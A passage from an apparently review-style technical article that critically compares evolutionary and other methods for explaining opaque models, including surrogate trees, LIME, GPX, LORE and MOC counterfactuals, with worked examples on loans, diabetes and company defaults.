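Evans and colleagues set out to explain models that included neural networks with 200 layers and ensembles of 500 trees. Zhou and Hu list the competing explanations as Bayesian rule lists (if-then lists chosen by a statistical method), logistic regression and two types of decision tree. The evolved trees reproduced the models' predictions about as well as these alternatives, and Evans and colleagues call them "far simpler".

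That is a good result if the competing trees were as small as they could be for the same F1. But tree learners often produce far more splits than they need, as CART did without a depth limit in the comparison by van der Linden and colleagues. A method that includes the number of splits in its fitness function would produce smaller trees than an unrestricted CART even with a mediocre search. A stricter test would limit every tree learner to the same number of splits and compare F1. Mei credits the method with a better trade-off between accuracy and interpretability but notes that its F1 could improve.

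The 200 layers may also be less impressive than they sound, because a network's depth is a poor guide to how complicated its answers are on a particular table of data. If one small tree can reproduce those answers, even a very deep network has learned something simple.

### How NSGA-II ranks six trees

An evolutionary algorithm has to rank its candidates before it can select among them, but two scores don't give a single order. Evans and colleagues use a modified version of NSGA-II, an algorithm from 2002 that has become a standard choice for such problems. (With other changes, it also drives MOC, a method for finding counterfactuals.) Here is how the original version would rank six surrogate trees:

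| Splits | F1 | Dominated by | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | none | first | infinite |
| 8 | 0.93 | none | first | 1.19 |
| 7 | 0.92 | none | first | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.88 | none | first | infinite |
| 9 | 0.90 | the 8-split and 7-split trees | second | infinite |
| 4 | 0.80 | the 3-split tree | second | infinite |

NSGA-II starts by sorting the trees into fronts. No other tree dominates any of the first four, so they form the first front. Neither of the remaining two dominates the other, so they form the second.

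Crowding distance separates the trees within a front. It measures the gap between a tree's two neighbours on each score, as a share of the front's whole range. On the first front, F1 has a range of 0.07 and the number of splits has a range of 17. The neighbours of the eight-split tree have 7 and 20 splits, so its distance is

(0.95 − 0.92)/0.07 + (20 − 7)/17 = 0.429 + 0.765 = 1.19

The neighbours of the seven-split tree have 3 and 8 splits, so its distance is

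(0.93 − 0.88)/0.07 + (8 − 3)/17 = 0.714 + 0.294 = 1.01

The trees at the two ends have a neighbour on only one side. NSGA-II gives them an infinite distance, which protects the extremes of the front.

In each generation, NSGA-II pools the parents with their offspring and fills the next population front by front. If these six trees compete for three places, the first front already has four candidates. The two end trees survive, and the eight-split tree takes the last place. No tree dominates the seven-split tree, but it drops out because its part of the front is more crowded. To choose a parent, the algorithm usually draws two trees at random and takes the one on the better front, or the less crowded one if they share a front.

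This procedure favours small trees more than one might want. The best tree with no splits is always at one end of the first front, because no tree can be smaller. Small trees are also easy to find, so they can fill the population before larger ones become accurate.

Mei reports this problem in experiments that evolved rules for routing vehicles. On all eight test problems, the best rule from plain NSGA-II produced routes that cost 3% to 9% more than those from a search that ignored size. A modified version, which concentrates on quality first and shifts to size later, produced routes that cost at most 1% more, and its rules were about half the size or less.

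### Weights and size limits

The two shortcuts from the auditor's earlier example, weights and caps, work here too. A weighted score would be F1 − λ × (number of splits), where λ is the penalty per split. The 20-split tree scores highest if λ is below about 0.0017, the eight-split tree if λ is between that and 0.01, and the three-split tree if λ is above 0.01.

No penalty per split makes the seven-split tree the sole best choice. At a penalty of exactly 0.01, it ties with the eight-split and three-split trees because the three lie on a straight line. If its F1 were 0.915 instead of 0.92, it would fall below that line, making the front non-convex. The tree would still be on the front, but no penalty would select it.

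A search capped at seven splits would still find it. Trying every cap from 3 to 20 takes 18 searches, but none of them has to be evolutionary. An exact method would prove each tree optimal at the sizes it can handle, and a greedy learner that adds one split at a time produces a tree of every size in a single run.

If the auditor's only goals are F1 and the number of splits, the ability to pursue both at once is a weak reason to choose evolution. The reason is stronger with a third goal, such as limiting how unequally the tree may treat two groups, because trying ten different limits would take the auditor 180 separate searches.

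### One tree from the whole front

According to the notes to the code, as joaovictortinoco reproduces them in *XAI*, each run ends with a set of Pareto-optimal trees, but Evans and colleagues use only the one with the highest F1. With these two goals, that is always the largest tree on the front, because any tree with more splits would need a higher F1 to be there. Among the six trees above, the method would choose the one with 20 splits. The program can also plot the front, but a user who saw only the chosen tree wouldn't know that a tree with eight splits has an F1 only 0.02 lower.

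Czajkowski and Kretowski (2016), who evolve trees from data, want decision makers to choose a tree from the Pareto front according to their own preferences about comprehensibility and accuracy.

The front may still have helped Evans and colleagues during the search. A tree with a dead split has the same F1 as the smaller tree without it, so NSGA-II tends to remove the useless parts. Larger trees can also inherit good branches from small, accurate ones. Mei's routing experiments give some support to this. They also kept only the most effective rule from each front, yet the modified algorithm cut the size of that rule by about half or more for similar quality.

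But the rival search in those experiments ignored tree size. A much simpler method would rank trees by F1 and use the number of splits only to break ties, which would also remove dead splits. Evolving surrogates with this method and with the front, using the same number of trees for each, would show whether the front gives the user a better tree.

### A greedy extractor that makes its own examples

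Evans and colleagues work with a fixed set of records, so the lower parts of a tree depend on very few of them. If 404 patients are spread over 16 leaves, the average leaf has only about 25. But the opaque model can also label new inputs, which makes extraction easier than learning from real outcomes, where labels exist only for past events.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, take advantage of this with a greedy method:

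1. They fit a statistical description to the existing inputs, so that they can generate new ones that look similar.
2. At each leaf, they generate new inputs that pass all the tests on the way to it. They use 1,000 at a time for a model that predicts diabetes.
3. They ask the opaque model to label these inputs, and find the split that reduces Gini impurity the most.
4. They split the leaf with the largest gain, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

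An older method, born-again trees (1996), also generates new examples, but it draws them from the whole population and discards those that don't reach the leaf. Few examples reach the deeper leaves, where new data is most needed.

Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity on a dozen further test problems, and their trees beat CART's on all of them, though not always by much. Their F1 score was 0.900 against CART's 0.818 for a random forest trained on prostate cancer data, and 0.970 against 0.967 for one trained on skin diseases. On the diabetes forest and a cart-pole policy, they also compared the methods at a range of tree sizes, and their trees had the highest fidelity at every size. They thus got a range of trade-offs between fidelity and size without an evolutionary algorithm.

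The extra examples also made the trees more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. With 20,000 examples at a time, 67% of the corresponding nodes were identical on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees. The auditor can't file a convincing report if debt is decisive in the tree from one run and missed payments are decisive in the next.

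The method is still greedy, so an XOR pattern gives it no gain to follow, even with unlimited examples. It also needs tens of thousands of queries for a tree with 15 splits, at 1,000 per leaf, while Evans and colleagues would need only 404 for the same patients. The bank's analysts could run tens of thousands overnight, but an outside auditor might have to pay for each query, or the interface might block her.

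Generating examples and evolving trees can be combined, though. An evolutionary algorithm could use a larger set of generated examples just as easily, and it might find the joint effects that a greedy learner misses.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could use their trees, which few of the studies described so far have done. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. For the diabetes forest, the students answered questions about an extracted tree with 15 splits and about a much shorter rule list. They did better with the tree (p = 0.02). One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the rule list applied to patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the tree's version of the question.

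Here the shorter explanation was harder to use, so having few splits or rules doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model. For cart-pole, the extracted tree had no significant advantage over a set of rules. The students were also a favourable audience, since most people who receive a loan decision have never read a decision tree.

### Right answers from the wrong feature

Suppose the loan model declines everyone who has missed a payment and ignores everything else. In the auditor's sample, 300 applicants have missed payments, and the same 300 happen to be the only ones with debts over $20,000. Two single-split trees, one testing missed payments and the other testing debt, would both have 100% fidelity on this sample.

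No search method can choose between the two trees from this sample, because their scores are identical. An exact method would prove both optimal. But the debt tree is not faithful to the model, so an applicant who relied on it could pay off her loans and be declined again.

The auditor can tell the two trees apart with new queries. She takes some of the applications and changes one fact at a time until equal numbers have both problems, only missed payments, only large debts, and neither. The missed-payments tree still agrees with the model every time, but the debt tree's fidelity falls to 50%. Fidelity therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

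This remedy has limits, because a model may respond erratically to combinations of facts that never appeared in its training data. Even a tree that agreed with the model on every possible input wouldn't reveal the model's internal steps, but it would show which facts can change a decision, which is usually what an applicant needs to know.

Bastani and colleagues describe a similar overlap in cart-pole. The simulation always starts from about the same place, so the cart's position and velocity are correlated, and a policy can use either one. As part of their user study, they also compared the answers that each explanation implied with the true answers from the model. For cart-pole, all the answers matched. The questions about the diabetes forest covered such things as what would happen if a patient stopped smoking. On the four questions they checked, the tree matched the forest on all four,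 and the rule list matched it on three.

### Rules for company defaults

A recent system is designed to account for this concern during the search. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026) studied 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms between 2015 and 2024, of which 6,695 defaulted. Their opaque model, XGBoost, combines many small trees to predict whether a firm will default in the following year. It had a balanced accuracy of 90.1% on firms outside its training data.

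Their method, DEXiRE-EVO, explains it by evolving ordered rule lists with NSGA-II, using 120 candidates and up to 500 generations. Its two goals are fidelity and, rather than size, agreement with CIU (contextual importance and utility), a separate technique that estimates how much each feature matters to a prediction. Rules score better if they test features that are important to the model according to CIU. In the loan example, this should favour missed payments over debt, provided CIU's estimates are right. CIU is itself a post-hoc explanation, so agreeing with it is evidence of faithfulness but not proof.

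DEXiRE-EVO averaged 85.6% fidelity over three versions of the data, compared with 83.2% for DEXiRE, the earlier method it extends. Its agreement with CIU was also higher, at 0.684 against 0.444, but a large gain was to be expected because only DEXiRE-EVO had this agreement as an objective. The gain in fidelity is more informative, but it is small, and the study includes no other rule-extraction methods. A greedy or exact tree fitted to the same predictions might have matched DEXiRE-EVO's fidelity.

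One of the resulting lists predicts that a firm will default if it is at least nine years old and its cash flow is no more than 2% of its assets, or if it is between nine and 40 years old and its accumulated losses are more than 8% of its assets. It predicts that every other firm will survive.

The list is easy to read, but its fidelity of 85.3% doesn't ensure that it correctly identifies the firms the model flags as risky. Fabbretti and colleagues measure fidelity by balanced accuracy, and only 1.4% of their yearly records precede a default. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 firms, roughly what its accuracy would suggest, and the rules agree with it on 85% of the firms it flags and 85% of those it clears. The rules would then flag 220 firms, but the model would have cleared 135 of them, more than half.

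### Explaining the model or replacing it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the creators of CORELS, thinks such errors are inherent in the approach. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she urges people to stop explaining black box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, and the person affected can't tell when. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the reasons it displays are the ones it uses.

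This objection is strongest when the extracted tree matches the original model most closely. If a single tree reproduces an ensemble of 500 trees almost perfectly, the bank could use that tree instead of the ensemble to make lending decisions. Some evolutionary researchers have reached the same conclusion, and *EVOTER* argues for evolving transparent models from the start.

Opaque models are usually defended as more accurate. Bastani and colleagues write that using an interpretable model often means giving up accuracy, but their own diabetes forest is a poor example. Its F1 score was only 0.24, while calling every patient high-risk would score about 0.21, given that 11.8% of their patients have diabetes.

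The case for an opaque model is stronger for the Italian firms, where XGBoost reached a balanced accuracy of 90.1% and logistic regression only 55.1%. But logistic regression may have been handicapped, because Fabbretti and colleagues coded regions and industries as ordered numbers, a poor fit for a model that adds up weighted inputs. The extracted rules suggest that a readable model could do far better than logistic regression. Their balanced accuracy would be about 78% if they differ from XGBoost equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. A rule list or small tree trained directly on the defaults might do better still. A lender would want to see how such a model compares before deciding that it needs XGBoost.

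However, Rudin's advice is for whoever chooses the model, and not everyone who needs an explanation can do that. The auditor can't make the bank use a different model, and a tree that she trained on repayment records wouldn't tell her why the existing one declines people. A regulator is in the same position, as is a small lender that buys credit scores from another company. For all of them, an imperfect surrogate may be the best overview they can get.

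An imperfect surrogate also does less harm if its users treat it as a source of leads to check. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the diabetes forest classified certain patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the forest and the data. A hospital that relied on the forest might have stopped offering preventive care to people who were healthy partly because they had received it.

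A lead like this only needs to be right often enough to be worth checking, but an explanation sent to a particular applicant has to be right about that applicant. The auditor can at least run the application through both the tree and the model, and withhold the tree's reason if they disagree. If they disagree too often, or if only a tree with hundreds of splits matches the model closely enough, the auditor can fit a local surrogate around each decision instead of using a single tree for everybody.

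## Explaining a single prediction with evolved formulas and samples

The best-known method for fitting a local surrogate is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many altered copies of an applicant, sends them to the model, and fits a linear model to the answers, giving more weight to the copies that differ least from the original. In the standard version, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) describe it in their survey *Which LIME should I trust?*, a copy at distance D gets the weight

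exp(−D²/σ²)

where σ is the kernel width. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. One might be that every extra $1,000 of debt lowers the chance of approval by two points.

LIME does not use evolution, but it could in two obvious places. The GPX method evolves a formula to replace LIME's linear model, and LORE evolves the altered copies of the input.

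### Where a straight line misleads

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a risk score of x², where x is the requested loan minus the usual loan for that income, in thousands of dollars. One applicant asked for the usual amount, so x = 0. Five copies of this application, with x set to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, get scores of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4.

The formula x·x fits these points perfectly, but the best straight line through them is flat, at a height of 2. An auditor who read the line's slope would conclude that the sum makes no difference, although any move away from the usual sum raises the risk. Giving the nearer copies more weight still gives a flat line, because the weights are the same on both sides.

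Other methods can also fit a curve. A tree that splits at −1.5 and 1.5 has a mean squared error of 0.13 on these points, compared with 2.8 for the line. A linear model with x² as an extra input would fit them exactly. Evolution is more useful when there are dozens of features and nobody knows which squares, products or ratios to add.

### GPX: evolving the formula

Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020) present GPX in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*. GPX draws 1,000 samples from a bell-shaped distribution around the input and records the model's prediction for each. Genetic programming then evolves 100 formulas, scoring each by how closely it reproduces those predictions. The search can leave features out, so the final formula may contain only two or three features.

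They tested it on 20 public datasets, half for classification and half for regression. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a deep neural network and a support vector machine (another common type of opaque model), and used it to explain 100 predictions from each model. They also explained the same 6,000 predictions with LIME and an ordinary decision tree, using the same samples.

| Explainer | Average error, regression | Average accuracy, classification |
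|---|---|---|
| GPX | 0.065 | 89.9% |
| Decision tree | 0.083 | 85.2% |
| LIME | 7.577 | 65.8% |

GPX was significantly better than LIME on both classification and regression. Zhou and Hu's claim that it also outperformed the decision tree holds only for classification, because the difference on regression was not significant (p = 0.33 after correction).

LIME's scores are suspiciously low. Its accuracy had a mean of 65.8% and a standard deviation of 33 points, which is only possible if it sometimes fell below 50%. With two classes, always predicting the more common one would get at least half the samples right. LIME's low scores may therefore result partly from how the comparison turned its output into classes, and not just from its use of linear models.

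Each explainer was also scored on the samples it was fitted to, which favours flexible explainers. A tree with no size limit could fit 1,000 distinct samples perfectly, so the tree that scored 85.2% must have been limited in size. A fairer test would use fresh samples and compare formulas and trees of similar length.

### Is a short formula easy to read?

Ferreira and colleagues print three evolved formulas. The first explains how a random forest of 2,000 trees priced one Boston home:

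price = (pupils per teacher)² × (nitric oxide level) / 28.39

The formula is short, and they say it makes it easy to see how each feature affects the price. But it would give a price 21% higher if there were 10% more pupils per teacher, and more air pollution would also raise the price, the opposite of what one would expect. The forest may behave like this near that home, but the fitness measure is another likely explanation. It rewards a formula for giving the right prices, not for rising and falling in the right places. If the forest's predictions hardly vary among the samples, a formula can score well by getting the general level right.

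The third formula predicts how far a patient's diabetes will progress:

158.525 + (body mass index) − 67.934 × (a blood measurement)

This is a straight line, which LIME could have produced. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a lower body mass index is relevant to slowing this patient's disease. But the software library that supplied the data rescales body mass index to run from about −0.09 to 0.17. Going from the lowest value to the highest changes the prediction by about 0.26 points, while patients' actual scores range from 25 to 346. The blood measurement affects the prediction about 70 times as much.

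A coefficient in a linear model means the same thing everywhere, while in the Boston formula the effect of pollution depends on the number of pupils per teacher. Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) argue in *Less is More* that genetic programming for interpretable models should focus on models of low complexity and find better ways to define interpretability, both of which would benefit GPX. The auditor could also fit a line first and accept a curved formula only if it is clearly more accurate on new samples.

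### LORE: evolving the examples

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which addresses a different weakness of LIME. If the model declines both an applicant and every randomly altered copy, the copies contain no information about what would have led to approval.

LORE therefore runs a genetic algorithm twice, once to find similar applicants who get the same decision and once to find similar applicants who get the other one. Each search starts with 500 copies of the applicant. Crossover swaps values between two candidates, and mutation replaces a value with one drawn from the data. In both searches, a candidate earns one point for getting the desired decision, plus 1 minus its distance from the applicant, on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact copy loses a point. For an applicant whom the model declined, the scores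 might be:

| Candidate | Distance | Score in search for "decline" | Score in search for "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, declined | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Slightly lower income, declined | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Higher income, approved | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

After ten generations, LORE pools the two final populations and fits an ordinary greedy decision tree to them. Most evolutionary algorithms search for one good candidate, but LORE uses the whole population. Zhou and colleagues write that the algorithm ensures a "dense and diverse" set of samples. The score rewards density but not diversity, so the samples could cluster around one stretch of the decision boundary.

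The explanation is the applicant's path through the tree, plus the paths to the other decision that require the fewest changes. In one example, the model denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or less: deny". The clerk could get the loan by earning more than 900 or by having a different job.

### What LORE's scores measure

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets about income, reoffending and credit, with three types of opaque model. They also replaced the genetic algorithm with simpler ways of choosing samples. The table shows how well the resulting trees agreed with the model on the samples used to fit them (an F1 score), on the input being explained, and on an input altered according to the tree to change the decision.

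| Source of samples | Fitted samples | Explained input | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.588 |
| Random, with the rarer decision oversampled | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.491 |
| Random | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.494 |

The first column looks best for LORE but is the least informative, because each tree was tested on a different set of samples. On the explained input, which was the same for all the methods, random sampling with oversampling, a very simple remedy, did slightly better than evolution.

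Evolution raised the model's agreement with LORE's tree on the suggested changes by about ten percentage points, but only to 59%. If the clerk started earning more than 900, the model might well decline them again, even though the tree had a fidelity of 0.993.

LORE agreed with the model on the explained input more often than LIME did in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model. LIME did better in the other three, including a perfect score when explaining a neural network on the credit data. Guidotti and colleagues also claim that LORE's rules are easier to understand than LIME's weights. That seems plausible, but they leave testing it with people to future work.

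### How near is nearby?

Suppose a model declines everybody with more than $20,000 of debt, and the applicant owes $19,000. If the altered copies have debts within $500 of the applicant's, the model approves them all and debt appears irrelevant. If the debts vary by up to $5,000, debt appears decisive. Both results are correct for the range sampled, but the applicant would get opposite explanations.

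In LIME, this choice depends on the kernel width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that a good width is hard to find, especially with many features. GPX bases the spread of its samples on the training data, which shows how much applicants vary but not how abruptly the model's decisions change.

LORE finds the boundary wherever it is, which is an advantage for the applicant with $19,000 of debt. For an applicant with no debt, it has to search much further away. The resulting tree is still called local, although it may describe a boundary that has little relevance to her case.

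### Would another run give the same reasons?

*Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME and traces it to the random choice of samples. With the x² model, even the sign of the slope can change between runs. The best line has a slope of +1 if the samples are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and −1 if they are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Fixing the random seed would make the program repeat one of these answers without improving it.

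The formula x² fits both sets of samples, so a more flexible explainer can sometimes be more stable, but it can also be less stable. For an applicant at x = 1, the formulas x² and 2x − 1 differ by only 0.01 when x is 0.9 or 1.1, so an evolutionary search could easily return either, even though they give 9 and 5 at x = 3. GPX also has two sources of randomness, the samples and the search.

Recent measurements show that the problem persists with thousands of samples. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) repeatedly explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, using LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP, but KernelSHAP used 60,000 model evaluations per explanation and LIME used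 only 5,000. In four of six tests, replacing people's exact ages with a few group values changed LIME's raw weight for age no more than rerunning LIME did.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) compared LIME and SHAP at the same sample setting in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets and counted how many of the top-ranked features had a reliable place in the ranking. With a random forest, LIME's count equalled or exceeded SHAP's on 36% of inputs in one dataset, 16% in another and none in the other two.

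LORE can also give an applicant different reasons when it is run again. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times on each input and compared the features in the resulting rules. For a neural network on the credit data, the average overlap was 0.69, where 1 means identical features. Anchor, a rule-based method from LIME's creators, was less consistent, with an average of 0.53.

*Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stabilised version of LORE that generates five sets of neighbours, fits a tree to each, and merges the trees into one. The researchers explained each input five times and measured the largest difference between the features used. This difference averaged 0.259 for the original LORE and 0.107 for the new version. LIME scored 0.159, so the original LORE was less stable than the method it was meant to improve on. SHAP scored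 much lower, at 0.017, partly because it compared every input with a single typical record, and a different record could have produced different explanations.

The improvement comes from merging trees, which works without evolution. When the researchers kept the merging but generated the neighbours at random, explanations for similar people were exactly as stable as with evolved neighbours on the reoffending data and slightly less stable on the income data. Evolution made a large difference only on the credit data.

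Evolution also took more than 90% of the running time. With a support vector machine on the credit data, the new version took 7.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.2 seconds for LIME. At the default settings, the new version's ten searches evaluate about 100,000 candidates to explain one decision.

### Applicants who could not exist

All these methods query the model about invented people, some of whom could not exist. GPX varies every feature independently, so it may create a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. LORE's mutation uses values that occur in the data, but it can still combine them in impossible ways. The 2022 study acknowledges this problem, using age and education level as an example. A model's predictions for such combinations may be erratic.

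Making the samples more realistic can make the explanations less repeatable. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested LIME on models that detect attacks in network traffic. In six of twelve settings, ordinary LIME chose the same top features every time. When the samples had to follow the rules of real network traffic, the average overlap in top features in those six settings fell to 0.575. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) found a similar pattern with images, with agreement between runs of 0.889 for ordinary LIME and 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants. High repeatability may therefore mean only that a method keeps testing the model on the same unrealistic samples.

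A dishonest bank can also use artificial samples to mislead the auditor. Patel cites Slack and colleagues, who showed that LIME and SHAP can produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model. The model behaves one way on realistic inputs and another on the artificial ones these methods generate.

The auditor could avoid this by using only real applications, but few will closely resemble any one applicant. Guidotti and colleagues tried this with the 100 real records most similar to each input. The trees agreed with the model on 92.4% of the explained inputs, about four percentage points below LORE, but on only 35% of the suggested changes.

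## Finding counterfactuals through a prediction interface

LORE's trees were wrong about the model for roughly 40% of the changes they suggested. A search for counterfactuals avoids this problem by testing every changed application on the model itself. The applicant then learns something true about the model, such as "it would have approved you for $6,000 instead of $10,000".

The model would usually approve many changed versions of an application, so the difficulty is choosing among them. In *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) treat this choice as a problem with four competing goals. Their method, MOC, needs only a model's outputs and returns a range of counterfactuals that trade these goals off differently, so it tests two parts of the evolutionary argument.

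### Four goals for one application

*counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) describes a software package that includes MOC and demonstrates it on German credit records. One applicant, a 30-year-old homeowner, has asked to borrow 12,680 marks over 21 months. A random forest gives this applicant a 38.2% probability of being a good risk. The researchers use MOC to search for changes that would raise the probability to at least 60% without altering age or years of employment.

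Each candidate x is a complete application with seven features. MOC compares it with the original application x* and gives it four scores, all of which should be low:

- Validity, o₁, is 0 if the model's prediction f(x) is in the target range. Otherwise it is the gap to the nearest edge of the range. The original application scores 0.6 − 0.382 = 0.218.
- Proximity, o₂ = (1/p) Σⱼ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*), is the Gower distance from the original, where p is the number of features. For a number, δ = |xⱼ − xⱼ*| / Rⱼ, where Rⱼ is the feature's range in the data. For a category, δ is 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ.
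- Sparsity, o₃, is the number of features for which xⱼ ≠ xⱼ*.
- Plausibility, o₄, is the Gower distance from x to the nearest real record.

Loan amounts in this dataset span 18,174 marks, so cutting the request by 5,220 marks gives a proximity score of 5,220 / 18,174 / 7 = 0.041 and a sparsity score of 1.

### What MOC changes in NSGA-II

MOC sorts candidates into fronts as NSGA-II does, but it varies them differently because an application contains both numbers and categories. It adds random noise to the numbers, draws new categories at random and flips yes-or-no answers. It then resets some features to the applicant's own values. Otherwise, nearly every feature would eventually differ from the original, and candidates with only one or two changes would be rare.

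MOC also measures crowding differently from standard NSGA-II. Suppose one candidate has a smaller loan, another has a shorter one, and their four scores are almost the same. Standard NSGA-II would treat them as crowded and might drop one. MOC adds the distance between their feature values to the usual crowding distance, so it is likely to keep both. This is useful because an applicant who can't manage with less money may still be able to take a shorter loan.

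MOC generates its first population only partly at random. It varies one feature of the application at a time to see how far the prediction moves, then changes the influential features more often. Users can also turn on a penalty that sends candidates whose predictions fall outside the target range to the back of the ranking.

### Three counterfactuals for one loan

The run returned 82 candidates, 40 of which reached the 60% target. Here are three of those:

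| Loan requested | Probability of good risk | Features changed | Distance from applicant | Distance from nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,460 | 67.8% | 1 | 0.0410 | 0.0422 |
| 7,054 | 68.2% | 1 | 0.0442 | 0.0390 |
| 6,435 | 70.4% | 1 | 0.0491 | 0.0341 |

None of the three dominates another, because the two distances add up to 0.083 in every row, so a smaller loan gains exactly as much plausibility as it loses in proximity. The applicant presumably wants to borrow as much as possible and would have no use for the second and third. Some of the other counterfactuals also lengthen or shorten the loan, and one changes its purpose, the applicant's housing and the number of credits as well. All 40 reduce the amount, which suggests the amount is the main obstacle.

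The 42 failures result from the Pareto front. An application with a tiny change is so close to the original that no successful candidate can dominate it, so MOC returns it even though the model's prediction misses the target. The package has a command to filter out such candidates.

*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (Doyle-Finch and Freitas, 2025) describes two other evolutionary methods that combine the goals into one score. CERTIFAI (2020) scores a counterfactual as 1 divided by its distance from the original and ignores how many features change. GeCo (2021) uses a distance d that is a weighted sum of the number of changes, the average change and the largest change. A valid candidate scores d, and an invalid one scores d + 1 + (1 − the probability of the desired outcome). Lower scores are better, so if d runs from 0 to 1, every valid candidate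 beats every invalid one. The weights in d still matter a lot. When GeCo's creators put more weight on the number of changes, each counterfactual changed a single feature by a large amount.

### The cost in queries

By default, the package uses a population of 20 and 175 generations. That takes 20 + 175 × 20 = 3,520 queries for one applicant, plus the initial queries needed to find the influential features. Explaining 100 declined applications would take the auditor more than 350,000 queries, compared with 1,000 for her global surrogate.

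For a model with few features, an exhaustive search can replace evolution with a similar number of queries. The auditor's loan model uses five facts. If she allows 20 values for each, 95 applications differ from the original in one fact and 3,610 differ in two. By trying all 3,705, she would find the smallest successful change on that grid or learn that no change to one or two facts works. Larger changes may rarely be needed, since MOC's candidates in the experiments by Doyle-Finch and Freitas changed fewer than two features on average.

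Trying every application soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Even with at most two changes, the same grid has about 69,000 applications for 20 features and 1.8 million for 100. A search that learns which features matter is much more useful when there are many features.

Two simple methods also work through an interface. WhatIf finds the most similar past application that got the other decision. The auditor has the model's past decisions on file, so this takes no new queries. NICE starts from a similar record with the desired outcome and copies its values into the applicant's record one at a time, keeping the most helpful copy in each round. If d features differ, it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 queries, which is 15 for five features and 5,050 for 100. One run of NICE takes fewer queries than MOC's default when no more than 83 features differ.

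In the package paper, Dandl and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with five types of model. They extended NICE to return many counterfactuals and ran it three times per applicant with different goals. They measured each set's hypervolume, the volume of the space of possible scores that the set dominates. MOC did best, closely followed by NICE. MOC's counterfactuals changed fewer features, and NICE's were closer to real data. NICE was faster than MOC with few features but took 17 times as long with 100. For a model with five features, three runs of NICE need at most 45 queries, so MOC seems to use too many queries for its small advantage.

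### Other searches that need only outputs

In the original MOC paper, Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with random search on ten datasets, giving both methods the same number of candidates. Every version of MOC had a better average hypervolume rank than random search in every generation, even the version that omitted the special starting population and the extra queries it requires. The advantage was clearest on datasets with many features. The ranks don't measure how large the advantage was.

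Bayesian optimisation may be a stronger alternative when queries must be limited. It fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses that model to choose the most promising next query. People typically use it with tens or hundreds of queries, and it tends to work less well as the number of features grows. MOC's benchmark doesn't include it, so the results don't show which method an auditor with 100 queries should choose.

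A program can also estimate a gradient from outputs by nudging each feature slightly and recording how the score changes. Each step takes one query per feature plus one for the starting point, so a hundred steps would need 600 queries for the five-fact model and 10,100 for a model with 100 features. This can work well if the score changes smoothly.

### What full access adds

The bank's analysts have more choices. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced counterfactual explanations in 2017, minimise

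λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original application, x′ the changed one, y′ the desired prediction and d a distance. They raise λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Gradient descent does this efficiently for a neural network whose weights are available.

Exact methods need the model's formula. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (Navas-Palencia, 2021) uses integer programming on scorecards, which add up points for each feature. In one scorecard, a risk rating from 59.5 to 63.5 earns 11.62 points, the next band earns 18.15, and a rating of 65.5 or more earns 25.44. For an applicant with a rating of 60 who is ten points short, moving up one band adds 6.53 points, which isn't enough, but moving up two adds 13.82, which is. The program searches every band of every feature together and returns the best combination for the chosen weights. It can also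 prove that no permitted change would succeed, which an evolutionary search can't do.

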